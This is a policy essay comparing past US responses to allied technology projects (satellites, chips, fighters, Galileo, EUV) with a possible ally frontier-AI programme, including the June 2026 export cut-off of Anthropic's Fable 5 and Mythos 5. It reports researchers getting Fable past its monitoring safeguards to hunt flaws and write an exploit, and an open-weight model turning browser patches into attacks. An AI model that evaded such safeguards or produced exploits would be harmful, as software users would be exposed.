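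France and West Germany merged their satellite projects in June 1967 to build Symphonie. They told the Americans that it was an experiment, which made it eligible for help. Within months, according to the CIA's *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program* (1970), French officials made it known that they saw it as the first step towards a working service. They wanted to carry telephone calls and television between Europe and French-speaking Africa, win more Intelsat contracts for European companies, and gain more weight with the superpowers.

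In October 1968, NASA said it would launch the Franco-German satellite Symphonie for a fee, provided that everyone agreed it was experimental. The French and Germans took this as a refusal to launch any commercial successor. They chose Europa II, a rocket that several European countries were developing together, even though it was less certain to work and would cost more.

American officials argued among themselves for the next four years. Robert McNamara, Johnson's defence secretary, had wanted Europeans to spend more on civilian space projects so that they would have less money for nuclear missiles, and so in 1966 Johnson had offered some help with Europe's rockets. The State Department and NASA also worried that strict limits would drive the Europeans to build everything themselves. But Comsat and the American aerospace industry wanted to keep the market, and from 1970 they were strongly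 supported by Clay Whitehead, who ran the new White House office for telecommunications.

The dispute centred on a voting rule. In October 1970 the State Department told the Europeans that the United States would launch a regional satellite unless Intelsat's members rejected it. The Europeans understood that a rejection would take two-thirds of the votes, so they would have needed only a little over a third to secure a launch. In February 1971 the department said that two-thirds would have to vote in favour. NASA's acting head warned that without a promise of American support in the vote, the change would wreck European participation in the next American space programmes. Nixon's public policy of October 1972 still made launches of communications satellites conditional on Intelsat's approval.

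Europa II failed in November 1971 and its sponsors cancelled it in April 1973, which left the two Symphonie satellites without a rocket. NASA launched them in December 1974 and August 1975. According to Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie*, it did so on condition that their owners use them only for experimental and humanitarian purposes.

American conditions for launching the Symphonie satellite probably mattered most by helping France persuade its partners to share the cost of Ariane, a European rocket that ten countries approved on 31 July 1973. France had wanted an independent launcher for years and had already built a launch site in French Guiana, but Britain preferred cheaper American rockets and West Germany was losing enthusiasm for European ones. *The genesis of Ariane 1*, published by the rocket's manufacturer, ArianeGroup, describes the impetus as the American refusal to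 launch Symphonie without a "draconian non-compete clause". The final launch agreement came in June 1974, eleven months after the decision to build Ariane, but earlier American statements could have influenced that decision, and historians generally think they did.

Ariane first flew in 1979 and later won more than half of the commercial launch market. Its early customers included Intelsat, whose business the American conditions had been meant to protect. According to a founder's account in Via Satellite, an Intelsat order in 1977 made it easier to argue for a private company to sell the rocket.

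### Chips and fighters in Japan

The United States acted against Japan's semiconductor industry after Japan had already caught up. By the mid-1980s Japanese companies led the world in memory chips, and American ones were leaving the business. The American industry complained that Japanese companies sold below cost abroad and that buyers in Japan avoided foreign chips. In a September 1986 agreement, Japan promised to monitor export prices and open its market. In a confidential side letter, it acknowledged the American hope that foreign companies would have a fifth of that market within five years. In April 1987 Ronald Reagan decided that Japan was not complying and put 100 per cent tariffs on about $300 million of Japanese goods.

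The United States obstructed Japan's advance in semiconductors, mainly for commercial reasons. The Pentagon also worried that American weapons, which needed advanced chips, might come to depend on foreign ones. Both motives were present in early 1987, when Fujitsu tried to buy Fairchild, a Californian chipmaker, and withdrew after the commerce and defence secretaries objected. The objectors feared strengthening Japan, which was winning the competition in chips. Foreign ownership alone can't have been the problem, because Fairchild already belonged to Schlumberger, a company with French roots.

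The foreign share of the Japanese market reached a fifth in late 1992, and American companies regained the world lead soon afterwards. Economists disagree about how much the agreement contributed, since American companies had also moved into more profitable chips such as processors. But it did raise the price of memory chips, which helped Samsung, a newcomer from South Korea, another American ally. Samsung later overtook the Japanese companies.

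In the same years Japan wanted to design its own fighter, the FSX. American officials pressed it to buy an American aircraft instead, partly so that the two air forces could work together easily and partly to reduce the trade deficit. Japan compromised in 1987 by agreeing to develop a modified F-16 with the United States. The State Department and the Pentagon had negotiated the deal for the sake of the alliance, but members of Congress and the Commerce Department then objected that it would teach Japan to build airliners at American expense.

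George H. W. Bush reopened the terms of the fighter agreement with Japan in 1989. American companies got about 40 per cent of the production work, and the United States withheld the source code for the flight-control computer. Congress passed a resolution with further restrictions, Bush vetoed it, and the Senate came within one vote of overriding him. Japanese engineers wrote their own flight-control software, and the aircraft, the F-2, entered service in 2000. It cost far more than an ordinary F-16, and Japan built fewer than a hundred. The conditions kept Japan from having a fully independent fighter, but its engineers still learned how to design much of one.

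In 1997 Congress banned exports of the F-22, an American stealth fighter, to every foreign government, to protect the technology that hides it from radar. Japan asked to buy the aircraft in the 2000s, but a 2007 leak of secret American data on naval defences from the Japanese navy weakened its case. The United States stopped ordering the F-22 in 2009. The ban is hard to explain as protection for American industry, because exports would have benefited the manufacturer and might have kept the production line open.

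The United States refused to sell Japan a finished aircraft but did not stop it from developing its own stealth fighter, and Japan flew a small experimental aircraft in 2016. The United States also offered the F-35, a less closely guarded stealth aircraft, which Japan bought in large numbers. On the five-step scale, this is toleration with a strong inducement to keep buying American aircraft.

### Galileo

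The European Union began work on Galileo, a civilian alternative to the American Global Positioning System (GPS), in the late 1990s, although the United States had offered GPS's civilian signals free to everyone since 1983. The American air force ran GPS and deliberately made the civilian signals less accurate until May 2000. It also had plans to deny the signals to enemies in particular regions.

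The main American objection to Galileo concerned radio frequencies. In a war, the United States planned to jam civilian navigation signals around the battlefield while its own forces used the M-code, a new encrypted signal on separate frequencies. If Galileo broadcast on the M-code's frequencies, the United States could not jam Galileo without also jamming the M-code, so it would have to let the enemy keep using satellite navigation or lose some of its own.

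On 1 December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the US deputy defence secretary, wrote to European defence ministers asking them to raise American concerns about Galileo with their transport ministers, who were about to discuss the project. SpaceDaily's *US Warns EU Above Galileo's Possible Military Conflicts* (2001) quotes the letter, in which Wolfowitz wrote that "acceptable solutions can be found" and did not ask Europe to drop the project. Loyola de Palacio, the European transport commissioner, nevertheless described the letter as pressure against Galileo and said such pressure had increased since the attacks of 11 September. The European Commission, in Times Higher Education's *Response to US action on frequencies to be used by Galileo*, called the American move unjustified but thought the technical problem could be solved.

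American officials worried about trade as well as jamming. In its March 2002 *Media Note Explains U.S. Position on GPS-Galileo*, the State Department said the United States saw "no compelling need" for Galileo, since GPS would meet everyone's needs. The department also feared that Europe would make the use of Galileo compulsory to raise money, at the expense of American manufacturers. Many Europeans saw this as the United States defending a monopoly. The Independent's *US general fuels rift over Galileo satellite* quotes the French president, Jacques Chirac, warning that Europe risked "vassal status" if it abandoned such projects.

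European ministers agreed to fund Galileo later that month, ending what Nardon (2016) describes in *Galileo and GPS* as long-running debates. The United States then bargained over the system's design. According to a leaked diplomatic cable on the news site Scoop, apparently from 2003, an American negotiator told Italian officials that the United States accepted Galileo "as a reality" but could not accept any overlap with the M-code. China agreed to invest in Galileo in 2003, which gave the United States another reason to settle.

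The United States and Europe signed an agreement on GPS and Galileo in June 2004. Europe moved its signals away from the US military's M-code, and both systems adopted a common civilian signal so that a single receiver could eventually use about twice as many satellites. The White House (2004) presented this as protecting allied security while improving the service for all users. To address commercial concerns, the *GPS-Galileo Agreement* (Office of Space Commerce) requires each side to consult the other before adopting rules that would in effect make one civilian system compulsory, and bars both from discriminating in trade.

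The United States had moved from mildly obstructing Galileo to accepting it on conditions that left it independent. It had little hope of preventing the project, because Europe had the money and could launch the satellites without American help, thanks partly to Ariane. The American demand was also limited, and engineers could meet it. If the Americans had insisted on being able to switch Galileo off, there would probably have been no agreement, because Europe was building the system to escape that kind of control.

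### When the United States helped

Chipmakers use light to print circuits onto silicon, a process called lithography, and light with a shorter wavelength can print finer lines. In the 1990s three American government laboratories were working on extreme ultraviolet light, or EUV, which promised much more powerful chips. In 1997 a group of American companies led by Intel agreed to pay the laboratories $250 million to develop it. The group needed manufacturers to turn the research into machines, and by then few of the good ones were American.

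Nikon of Japan was the obvious choice because it had half the world market, but critics objected to it for the same reason. American suppliers had less than a tenth of the market, and the critics feared that Nikon would take the research back to Japan and drive them out of business (Schacht and McLoughlin, 1998, *Cooperative Research and Development Agreements and Semiconductor Technology*). The consortium's supporters replied that it was paying for the work and should be able to choose the best supplier. The Commerce Department hoped that the new technology would help the United States "regain leadership in international markets", and it discussed setting up another consortium of American companies.

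Nikon was not admitted to EUV-LLC, but ASML, a smaller Dutch company, joined in June 1999, according to Photonics Online's *ASML Joins EUV-LLC Team* (1999). As conditions of joining, ASML promised to build a factory in the United States to supply all its sales there and to set up an American research centre, according to an American official cited in an EE Times article, which is quoted in the online discussion *Dutch Align with US Export Controls on Some ASML Chip Tools*. In 2001, ASML bought Silicon Valley Group, one of the last American lithography companies.

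Market position explains better than alliance why Washington treated Nikon and ASML differently, since Japan and the Netherlands were both allies with long-standing American defence commitments. Nikon was a leading company from a country that had recently beaten American chipmakers, while ASML looked like a useful counterweight to Nikon. This fits Grieco's view that a state minds a partner's gains more when its own position is slipping. The case also shows how badly a patron can misjudge who will gain. *EUV LLC* (Gwyn and Wurm, 2008) describes the programme as growing from three years to six. It fed into two more decades of development, mostly at ASML and its suppliers. ASML is now the only company in the world that makes EUV machines, which gives the Netherlands some bargaining power.

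Japan's next fighter is a more deliberate case of assistance than ASML, since nobody in 1999 was knowingly helping the Dutch government towards independence. Japan first looked to Lockheed Martin for help, but wanted to be free to modify and upgrade the aircraft itself. In December 2022 it joined Britain and Italy in a project to have a new fighter in service by 2035. The United States supported the collaboration in a joint statement by the Pentagon and the Japanese defence ministry that same day, even though American companies stood to lose a large order.

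By 2022 the United States worried far more about China than about Japanese industry, and a stronger Japanese air force would help against China. Japan was also buying so many F-35s that it would depend on American aircraft for decades. American support consisted mostly of words and an offer to discuss compatible drones, so "tolerate" is a better label than "assist". The United States did not offer to share its own next fighter, the F-47. In March 2025 Donald Trump said that any version for allies would probably be toned down by about 10 per cent, because some day they might not be allies.

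### Security or commerce?

Officials usually gave several reasons for a restriction, and security was a more respectable reason to give than profit. One way to distinguish security motives from commercial ones is to check whether American companies lost or gained from the restriction. Control Data and IBM lost sales because of the ban on computers for French weapons, and Lockheed lost sales because of the ban on exporting the F-22, so a commercial motive is unlikely in either case. Comsat, however, gained from the conditions on Symphonie, and American chipmakers gained from the 1986 agreement.

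| Case | American response | Main motive | What the ally built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputers, France | Obstructed weapons work, allowed civilian sales | Security | A state-backed computer company, which failed to match the Americans |
| Gas centrifuges, three European allies | Attached a condition of secrecy | Security | A successful enrichment industry |
| Symphonie, France and West Germany | Attached a ban on commercial use | Commercial | The Ariane rocket |
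| Semiconductors, Japan | Obstructed | Mostly commercial | Japan already led the market, but later lost ground |
| FSX, Japan | Attached conditions | Mixed | A fighter based on the F-16 |
| F-22, Japan | Refused to sell, but tolerated Japan's own work | Security | An experimental aircraft, then a joint project |
| Galileo, European Union | Obstructed, then attached conditions | Mostly security | An independent navigation system |
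| EUV lithography, the Netherlands | Assisted, with conditions | Commercial | The world's only EUV machines |
| Next fighter, Japan with Britain and Italy | Tolerated, with public support | Security | Still in development |

The security restrictions were mostly narrow. Washington objected to computers in one division of one French agency, to the publication of centrifuge research, and to Galileo's use of certain frequencies, and in each case the ally kept a large civilian programme. Commercial restrictions were harder to satisfy because they were meant to keep the ally from succeeding. Comsat, for example, objected to competition, so no redesign of Symphonie could have satisfied it.

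The United States never tried to stop an ally from having any of these technologies, as it did with South Korea's plutonium plant, and it never threatened to withdraw its protection over a satellite or a chip. It did resist and then accept the French computers and Galileo, as in the nuclear cases, but the stakes were lower and it applied much less pressure. Civilian uses probably explain part of the difference, since they gave American companies a reason to sell and allies an innocent reason to buy. But none of these technologies could destroy a city by itself, so the cases don't show how Washington would treat one that was both commercially valuable and extremely dangerous. The centrifuge comes closest, and Washington settled for keeping that technology secret.

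### Did refusal create the rival?

Ariane, the European rocket, is the best example of a US restriction that backfired, though the restriction only strengthened an ambition that France already had. The French computer programme also followed an American refusal, but it failed. A refusal can persuade an ally's government to pay for a project, but the project still needs customers. Europe had already built rockets and a launch site by 1973, and its governments had their own satellites to launch on Ariane. CII, the company created under the computer programme, had to sell to ordinary businesses, which could buy from IBM instead.

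Generous access to a technology does not always stop allies from building their own. Europe built Galileo although GPS was free, because the United States could have degraded or withheld the signal. But an ally may well stop making what it can buy from a seller it trusts. Britain cancelled Black Arrow, its own small satellite launcher, in 1971, largely because American rockets were cheaper. The rocket put one satellite into orbit that year, and Britain has not built another launcher of that kind since.

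The well-known cases exaggerate how often the United States resisted its allies, because historians write about quarrels and ordinary licences leave little trace. Few people outside the space industry have heard of Black Arrow, for example. Another example is from 1973, when General Electric wanted to build an airliner engine with the French state company SNECMA, using technology from the engine of the B-1 bomber. According to the Office of the Historian's *France, 1973–1976*, Nixon approved the project on condition that France protected the technology and did not seek new tariffs on American aircraft. The resulting engine, the CFM56, became one of the best-selling jet engines ever made, and both countries still profit from the partnership.

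As with nuclear weapons, the list also leaves out allied projects that never began, which are even harder to find than the licences. Some perhaps never began because American products were good enough.

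## Does AI resemble these earlier technologies?

Like computers and satellites, frontier AI has a large civilian market, but some researchers expect it to become powerful enough to upset nuclear deterrence. If American officials come to agree, they may resist an ally's frontier AI much harder than they resisted Galileo.

### How a small lead could become a large one

AI companies already rely on coding agents to help build their next models. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how this could lead to an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do even more of the research. The paper cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts. More than half gave at least even odds that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

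If research speeds up in this way, a follower can stay the same number of months behind while the gap in capability grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leading lab takes 12 months to build its first generation of AI, and that each later generation takes half as long as the one before. The follower moves at the same pace but starts six months later. After 18 months, the leader has finished two generations and the follower has finished one. After 22.5 months, the leader has finished four and the follower is still working on its second.

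A lead could also grow through ordinary business. A model from RAND, an American research institute, compares rival blocs by their AI technology, how widely they use it, and how much hardware and capital they own. In some simulations advanced AI speeds up AI research directly, while in others widespread use earns money that pays for more investment. Depending on the conditions, the rivals converge or the gap grows irreversibly.

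The most extreme result of frontier AI would be a decisive strategic advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines this as a state's ability to "secure its preferred outcomes across all levers of power" and to keep that position indefinitely. A state might gain this advantage through new weapons, devastating cyberattacks or covert influence over other countries' politics.

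Patell and Guest doubt that such an advantage is possible, because a nuclear-armed rival could still retaliate. To prevent that, the leading state would have to find the rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or shoot down almost everything they fired. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that even a superintelligent AI would struggle to overcome the rival's countermeasures. Others expect spies to steal the leader's advances before it can use them.

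American policy will depend on what officials believe, whether or not they are right. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes the dominant view in American politics as a wish to keep a general technological lead over China, which does not require a race to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump saying, "We are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so." "All others" includes allies, though the statement may be only a boast.

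### What an ally could do with its own system

An ally that reached the frontier just as AI began to automate research could equal or even overtake America. It could promise never to exploit its position, but Washington would have reason to doubt it. Patell and Guest explain why adversaries would find such promises from America hard to believe, and their reasoning also applies to an ally's promises to Washington. Any penalty for breaking the promise may look trivial beside what a dominant state could gain, and the government that made it may lose power or change its mind. Britain's long record as a junior partner is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave if it were dominant.

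A second danger is that the model leaks. A. Q. Khan's stolen centrifuge designs were useful only after Pakistan had built and run the machines, whereas someone who copied a model's parameters could use them as soon as they had enough chips. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from the research organisation Epoch AI, reported in October 2026 that GLM 5.3, a Chinese model whose parameters are public, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. Each attack cost roughly $1,000.

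An ally might also publish its model deliberately. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Leicht considered an open model that trailed the frontier by four months. American agencies would know that any dangerous capability they found would reach terrorists and hostile states four months later. American companies would have four months to sell an exclusive product before a free one undercut it. Washington could address both theft and publication by setting conditions, much as it asked three allies to keep their centrifuge research secret. The ally could accept those conditions and remain independent.

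Conditions are less reassuring for loss of control, where an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they can't stop it. The harm could spread beyond the country that built the system. If each frontier lab had an independent 1 per cent chance a year of causing such a disaster, the annual chance of at least one would be about 3.0 per cent with three labs and 3.9 per cent with four. The increase would be smaller if the ally's lab stayed behind the leaders, since the most dangerous capabilities would probably appear first in the leaders' systems. It would be larger if the ally neglected safety to catch up, the behaviour Rendall and colleagues fear from any race.

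### The Vassal's Wager

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) considers where a compounding lead in AI would end. It assumes that governments do not agree to prevent dangerous AI development and that AI automates the main bottlenecks in AI research. Under these assumptions, whoever has the best AI for research pulls ahead in every important capability, including military power. Either one superpower becomes permanently dominant, humanity loses control of AI, or a superpower that is about to lose starts a major war by attacking the leader's AI programme.

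According to the paper, middle powers are likely to have little influence over which of these happens. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay the superpowers by withholding parts of the supply chain, but the superpowers would probably replace those parts within a few years. Middle powers with nuclear weapons could threaten to use them, but such a threat would be all or nothing, and nobody could say exactly what would trigger a strike.

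A middle power may therefore make what the paper calls the Vassal's Wager, allying with one superpower in the hope that it wins. The wager succeeds only if the superpower gets the decisive AI first, keeps control of it, avoids a war with its rivals, and then chooses to respect its ally's sovereignty. If an ally gives the United States a 60 per cent chance of being first and an 80 per cent chance at each later step, given success at the earlier ones, the wager has a chance of about 31 per cent.

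If the ally had its own frontier AI, those odds would improve less than the word "vassal" suggests. The United States might be more likely to respect the ally's sovereignty, but the ally's AI would not stop a war with China or keep American systems under control. In the example, even if Washington were certain to respect the ally's sovereignty, the odds would rise only from 31 to 38 per cent.

The paper's bleak conclusion depends most on its assumptions that a lead keeps growing and that the leader can turn it into overwhelming force. If followers keep catching up, or nuclear weapons still deter attacks, the leader can't ignore everyone else. The lack of an international agreement matters less, because a race without one could still end with several strong competitors.

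If middle powers cannot compete, as claimed, the wager is necessary, but a superpower also has no reason to stop their projects. Its motive would be strongest while officials expected someone to become dominant soon and an ally still had time to catch up. That period could be short, because the accelerating AI progress that made officials worry about an ally catching up would soon make catching up unlikely.

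An ally also has more bargaining power before the race ends than after it. Forethought, a research organisation, advises middle powers to use the leverage they have because the United States needs their help to beat China. Chatham House calls the United Arab Emirates, which exchanged capital and energy for access to advanced models, "a valued partner, not a vassal state". These bargains could influence what the United States does while it still needs partners, but the paper is about what it might do afterwards.

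### How closely do others follow?

The main evidence against a runaway lead is that open-weight models have stayed within months of the best closed ones.

| Date of finding | What the researchers compared | How far open-weight models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General capability (Epoch AI) | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | General capability (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| August 2026 | Cyber capability (UK AI Security Institute) | 4 to 7 months |
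| September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Cyber capability (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |

The tests in the table differ, so it does not show a steady trend. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), which reported the British institute's estimate, described the gap in cyber capability as closing. But Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) said the gap in general capability had widened slightly since the previous October. The lag in cyber capability, which matters most to security agencies, appears to be longer than the lag in general capability.

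A lag in months can also make followers look closer than they are. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compared models on a different index in June. The open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching an American model released 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model had already reached 60. The four-month lag Epoch reported came with an average gap of eight points on its capability index. The frontier on that index has advanced by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so eight points is nearly seven months of progress.

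Followers can stay close behind the leaders without being able to overtake them. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, while Chinese models trailed by seven months on average and never by less than four. Some followers rely on distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. They would fall further behind if the leaders found a way to prevent distillation.

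If anyone can download a model about six months behind the frontier, stopping an ally from building a similar one achieves little. The United States might even welcome an ally's model, because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and an allied government might otherwise use one. An ally that aimed to match or beat the best American models would concern the United States more.

### A product and a partner

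Most customers do not need the best model. ORF Middle East, a research centre, judges that Chinese open-weight models are good enough for most business work and cost a fraction of what American models do. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) think the newest ones can do many of the coding and agent tasks that produced Anthropic's rapid growth (*Are Open Models Catching Up?*). An ally's model would enter a market that already has cheap competitors, so blocking it would do little to protect American prices.

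How much a great power restricts AI may depend on how it expects to benefit from it. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* notes that a government which sees AI as a decisive military resource will guard it closely, even from third parties. If the benefits are mainly economic, a great power gains by selling its AI widely, including to allies. Even then, it may not welcome an ally as a competitor, as Comsat's campaign against European satellites showed.

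An ally's lab could also strengthen the American side against China. *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* (Vashistha 2026) cites Epoch's estimates that the United States received about 72 per cent of the world's new AI computing capacity between 2022 and June 2026, China 10 per cent, and all other countries together 18 per cent. If American allies pooled half of that 18 per cent, they would still have only an eighth as much new capacity as the United States, but they would add nearly as much to the American side as China received.

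That calculation overstates the allies' computing power, since American companies own some of the data centres abroad. The same chips might also achieve more in an American lab with experience using them. Forethought suggests that middle powers could support the American effort in return for access to its AI, which would strengthen the coalition without creating another frontier lab. The best argument for a separate lab is that allied engineers might find a method the Americans had missed, or keep a frontier system running if sabotage or an accident stopped the American ones.

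### How AI differs from nuclear weapons

| | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI | Likely effect on the patron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Plants are hard to hide for long, and a test is obvious | Data centres are obvious, but a model's abilities are not | It may act too early or too late |
| Inputs | Uranium or plutonium from specialised plants | Chips, electricity, data and skilled staff | It can block chips more easily than talent |
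| Civilian use | Power stations use related technology, but not bombs | One model can serve businesses and armed forces | It can't easily restrict only the military use |
| Ownership | Governments | Mostly private companies | Its own companies lobby for and against restrictions |
| Speed | Programmes usually take years | Developers replace models within months | It has less time to bargain |
| Legal norms | A treaty, inspections and export rules | No treaty forbids training a frontier model | It can't accuse the ally of breaking a promise |

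The biggest difference may be that an AI programme is never finished. Once France had tested a bomb, American pressure could not take away France's ability to deter an attack, and a few French bombs remained useful however many the Americans built. An ally that reached the AI frontier would need more chips and new discoveries to stay there. Washington could still set back the ally's programme, so reaching the frontier might not end the dispute.

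AI capabilities are harder to measure than a nuclear programme, and this works against the ally. American analysts could estimate how much plutonium Dimona might make in a year. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI can't be counted like aircraft or missiles, and that measurements of its capabilities are imprecise. Washington could infer from a data centre drawing several gigawatts that an ally was trying to build frontier AI, but not whether its newest model was a year behind or level with the best. If the ally released the model, anyone could test it. If it kept the model for government use, American officials might have to guess, and cautious officials might assume it was level with the best.

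For civilian uses of AI, France's supercomputers are a better comparison than its bombs. Washington distinguished between civilian and military buyers of supercomputers, but that would be much harder with AI, because a model that fixes software flaws for a bank can find the same flaws for an army. Civilian technology can also change the balance of power by itself. OpenAI gives the example of the marine chronometer, a clock invented for commercial navigation that helped European navies reach countries they could not previously threaten.

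Private ownership gives the patron a gentler option than it had with nuclear weapons, because one of its companies can buy the ally's lab, as Google bought the British lab DeepMind. It also divides the patron's industry, since an allied lab would take customers from American model developers but buy chips from American chipmakers.

The lack of a treaty limiting frontier AI probably helps the ally. Because the ally would not be breaking a commitment, other allies might see American sanctions as plain self-interest, which would make obstruction more damaging to the alliance. But it also means that no inspectors can reassure Washington about what the ally is doing.

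### Which future makes obstruction likely?

Winter-Levy and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, reduce much of this uncertainty to two variables, which together give four possible worlds. The variables are how fast the frontier advances and the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and open-weight or other cheap alternatives.

The paper calls the combination of fast progress and a large gap Chokepoint World. In this scenario, one company or a small group builds systems that others can't easily copy, partly because the leading labs have learned to block distillation and protect their methods. Export controls help the United States keep its lead in chips, and the gap with China grows quickly. According to the paper, Washington then has the incentive and the capacity to restrict access to the best systems, and the cut-off of June 2026 is an early sign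 of this.

Their argument is about access to American models, but it applies at least as strongly to an ally's own project. An independent lab could give others the capabilities Washington was trying to contain, and it would still need chips that Washington could withhold. Under the simple rule for obstruction, the possible damage and the leverage at stake would both be high. American officials might first offer the ally special access, much as they sold Japan the F-35, and obstruct the project only if the ally continued with it.

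Of the other three worlds, Tiered Access combines slow progress with a large gap, Transform or Die combines fast progress with a small gap, and Adopt for Advantage combines slow progress with a small gap. The likely response to an ally's own project differs in each.

| World | Progress | Gap | Likely American response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Obstruct, and perhaps try to prevent |
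| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Attach conditions, with some obstruction to protect American companies |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Tolerate, but press for security and limits on publication |
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Tolerate, with ordinary trade disputes |

In Tiered Access, slower progress would give Washington time to negotiate and less fear that one mistake would be permanent, so the result might resemble the FSX fighter dispute. In Transform or Die, AI could be very dangerous, but stopping one ally would not contain the danger when cheap models were close behind the frontier. The United States would have more reason to ask the ally for help with defence. Adopt for Advantage is the world most like the market for ordinary computers, and the worst an ally would probably face there is a dispute over subsidies.

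China's aims could change these predictions. The third variable in Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is whether China is determined to win at the frontier. If China were racing hard and close to winning, an ally's lab would be more valuable to the United States, even in Chokepoint World. If China were far behind, the United States would need the ally's help less and could risk a dispute.

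The evidence from late 2026 does not clearly match one world. Because progress is fast, the closest matches are Chokepoint World and Transform or Die, which differ in the size of the gap. A six-month gap may matter little to a company choosing software, but a great deal to an intelligence agency trying to fix security flaws before an enemy finds them. The Commerce Department and the Pentagon could therefore look at the same ally's project and disagree about which world they were in.

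## What did the June 2026 cut-off from American models show?

The June 2026 cut-off is the clearest case so far of the United States denying frontier AI to its closest allies, and Winter-Levy and colleagues treat it as an early sign of Chokepoint World. But it concerned American models, followed a security scare and lasted eighteen days. Its implications for an ally's own project therefore depend on why officials acted and why they stopped.

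### How foreigners got access

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of companies a preview of Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The programme, Project Glasswing, was for defensive work. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, evaluated the preview the same month. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, Mythos was the first model to finish the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

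The European Commission had recently gained access when the cut-off came, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) describes American officials' concern that Mythos had gone to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications provider.

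On 2 June Donald Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary process for the government to test the most capable models before release. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that the US government would see these models before any other "trusted partner". The order therefore put allies behind the US government in access to new models, ten days before the US cut them off.

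On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable, but smaller AI systems monitored its conversations and blocked requests that seemed to seek help with a cyberattack. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to approved partners. Amazon researchers then found a way to make Fable look for software flaws despite the safeguards, and in one case Fable wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The Next Web reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior American officials about the finding.

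### The directive of 12 June

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Lutnick forbade the company to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence for each case. According to News Times (2026), whose report was based on a copy of the letter that Bloomberg had seen, he threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

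Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched off both models for all customers, including Americans. Its older models stayed available. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding and objected that a narrow flaw should not force the company to recall a product with hundreds of millions of users.

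Under American export law, if a company in California shows controlled technology to a British engineer in the next room, this counts as an export to Britain, because the engineer could take the knowledge home. The company needs the same licence for this "deemed export" as it would need to send the technology to London, although sharing it with permanent residents of the United States is normally exempt. Lutnick's directive therefore covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and it could also affect the company's customers. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warns that a business might break the rule if a foreign employee used an internal tool that passed requests to Fable automatically.

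Applying this rule to an online model was new. Someone who asks Fable a question gets an answer but never receives the model's parameters. Commerce Department opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 had advised companies that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the fullest legal analysis of the episode, notes that Congress was still considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access. The department was apparently using a power the bill's sponsors thought it lacked.

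Lutnick cited two legal powers. One allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows controls on products that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The legal reason for shutting out a British user was therefore that the model might reach China or Russia, and Britain itself did not have to be a danger. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using the second power against all foreigners. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, arguing partly that it exceeded the government's authority.

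Allied governments reacted within days. Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, asked for an exemption for British citizens and companies. An American official told the New York Post that exempting any country, even a G7 ally, would be "completely illogical" (article reproduced in Awesome Capital, *Trump officials won’t let G7 access Anthropic’s most advanced AI models*, 2026). The State of AI reported that Mark Carney cited the episode before that month's G7 summit as a warning against relying too heavily on American technology, and that European officials renewed their calls for AI sovereignty.

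### An uneven return

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies. His letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), removed the licence requirement for the institutions on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Lutnick did not mention Fable, and he reserved the right to change the requirements again.

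Four days later the government lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new safeguard that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, in exchange for lifting the controls, Lutnick got Anthropic to promise that it would tell the government about malicious use, search for security problems and address them, and contribute to standards for later models.

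| From | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public, worldwide | Approved partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | More than 100 American institutions |
| 1 July | The public, worldwide | American institutions, with foreign partners still waiting |

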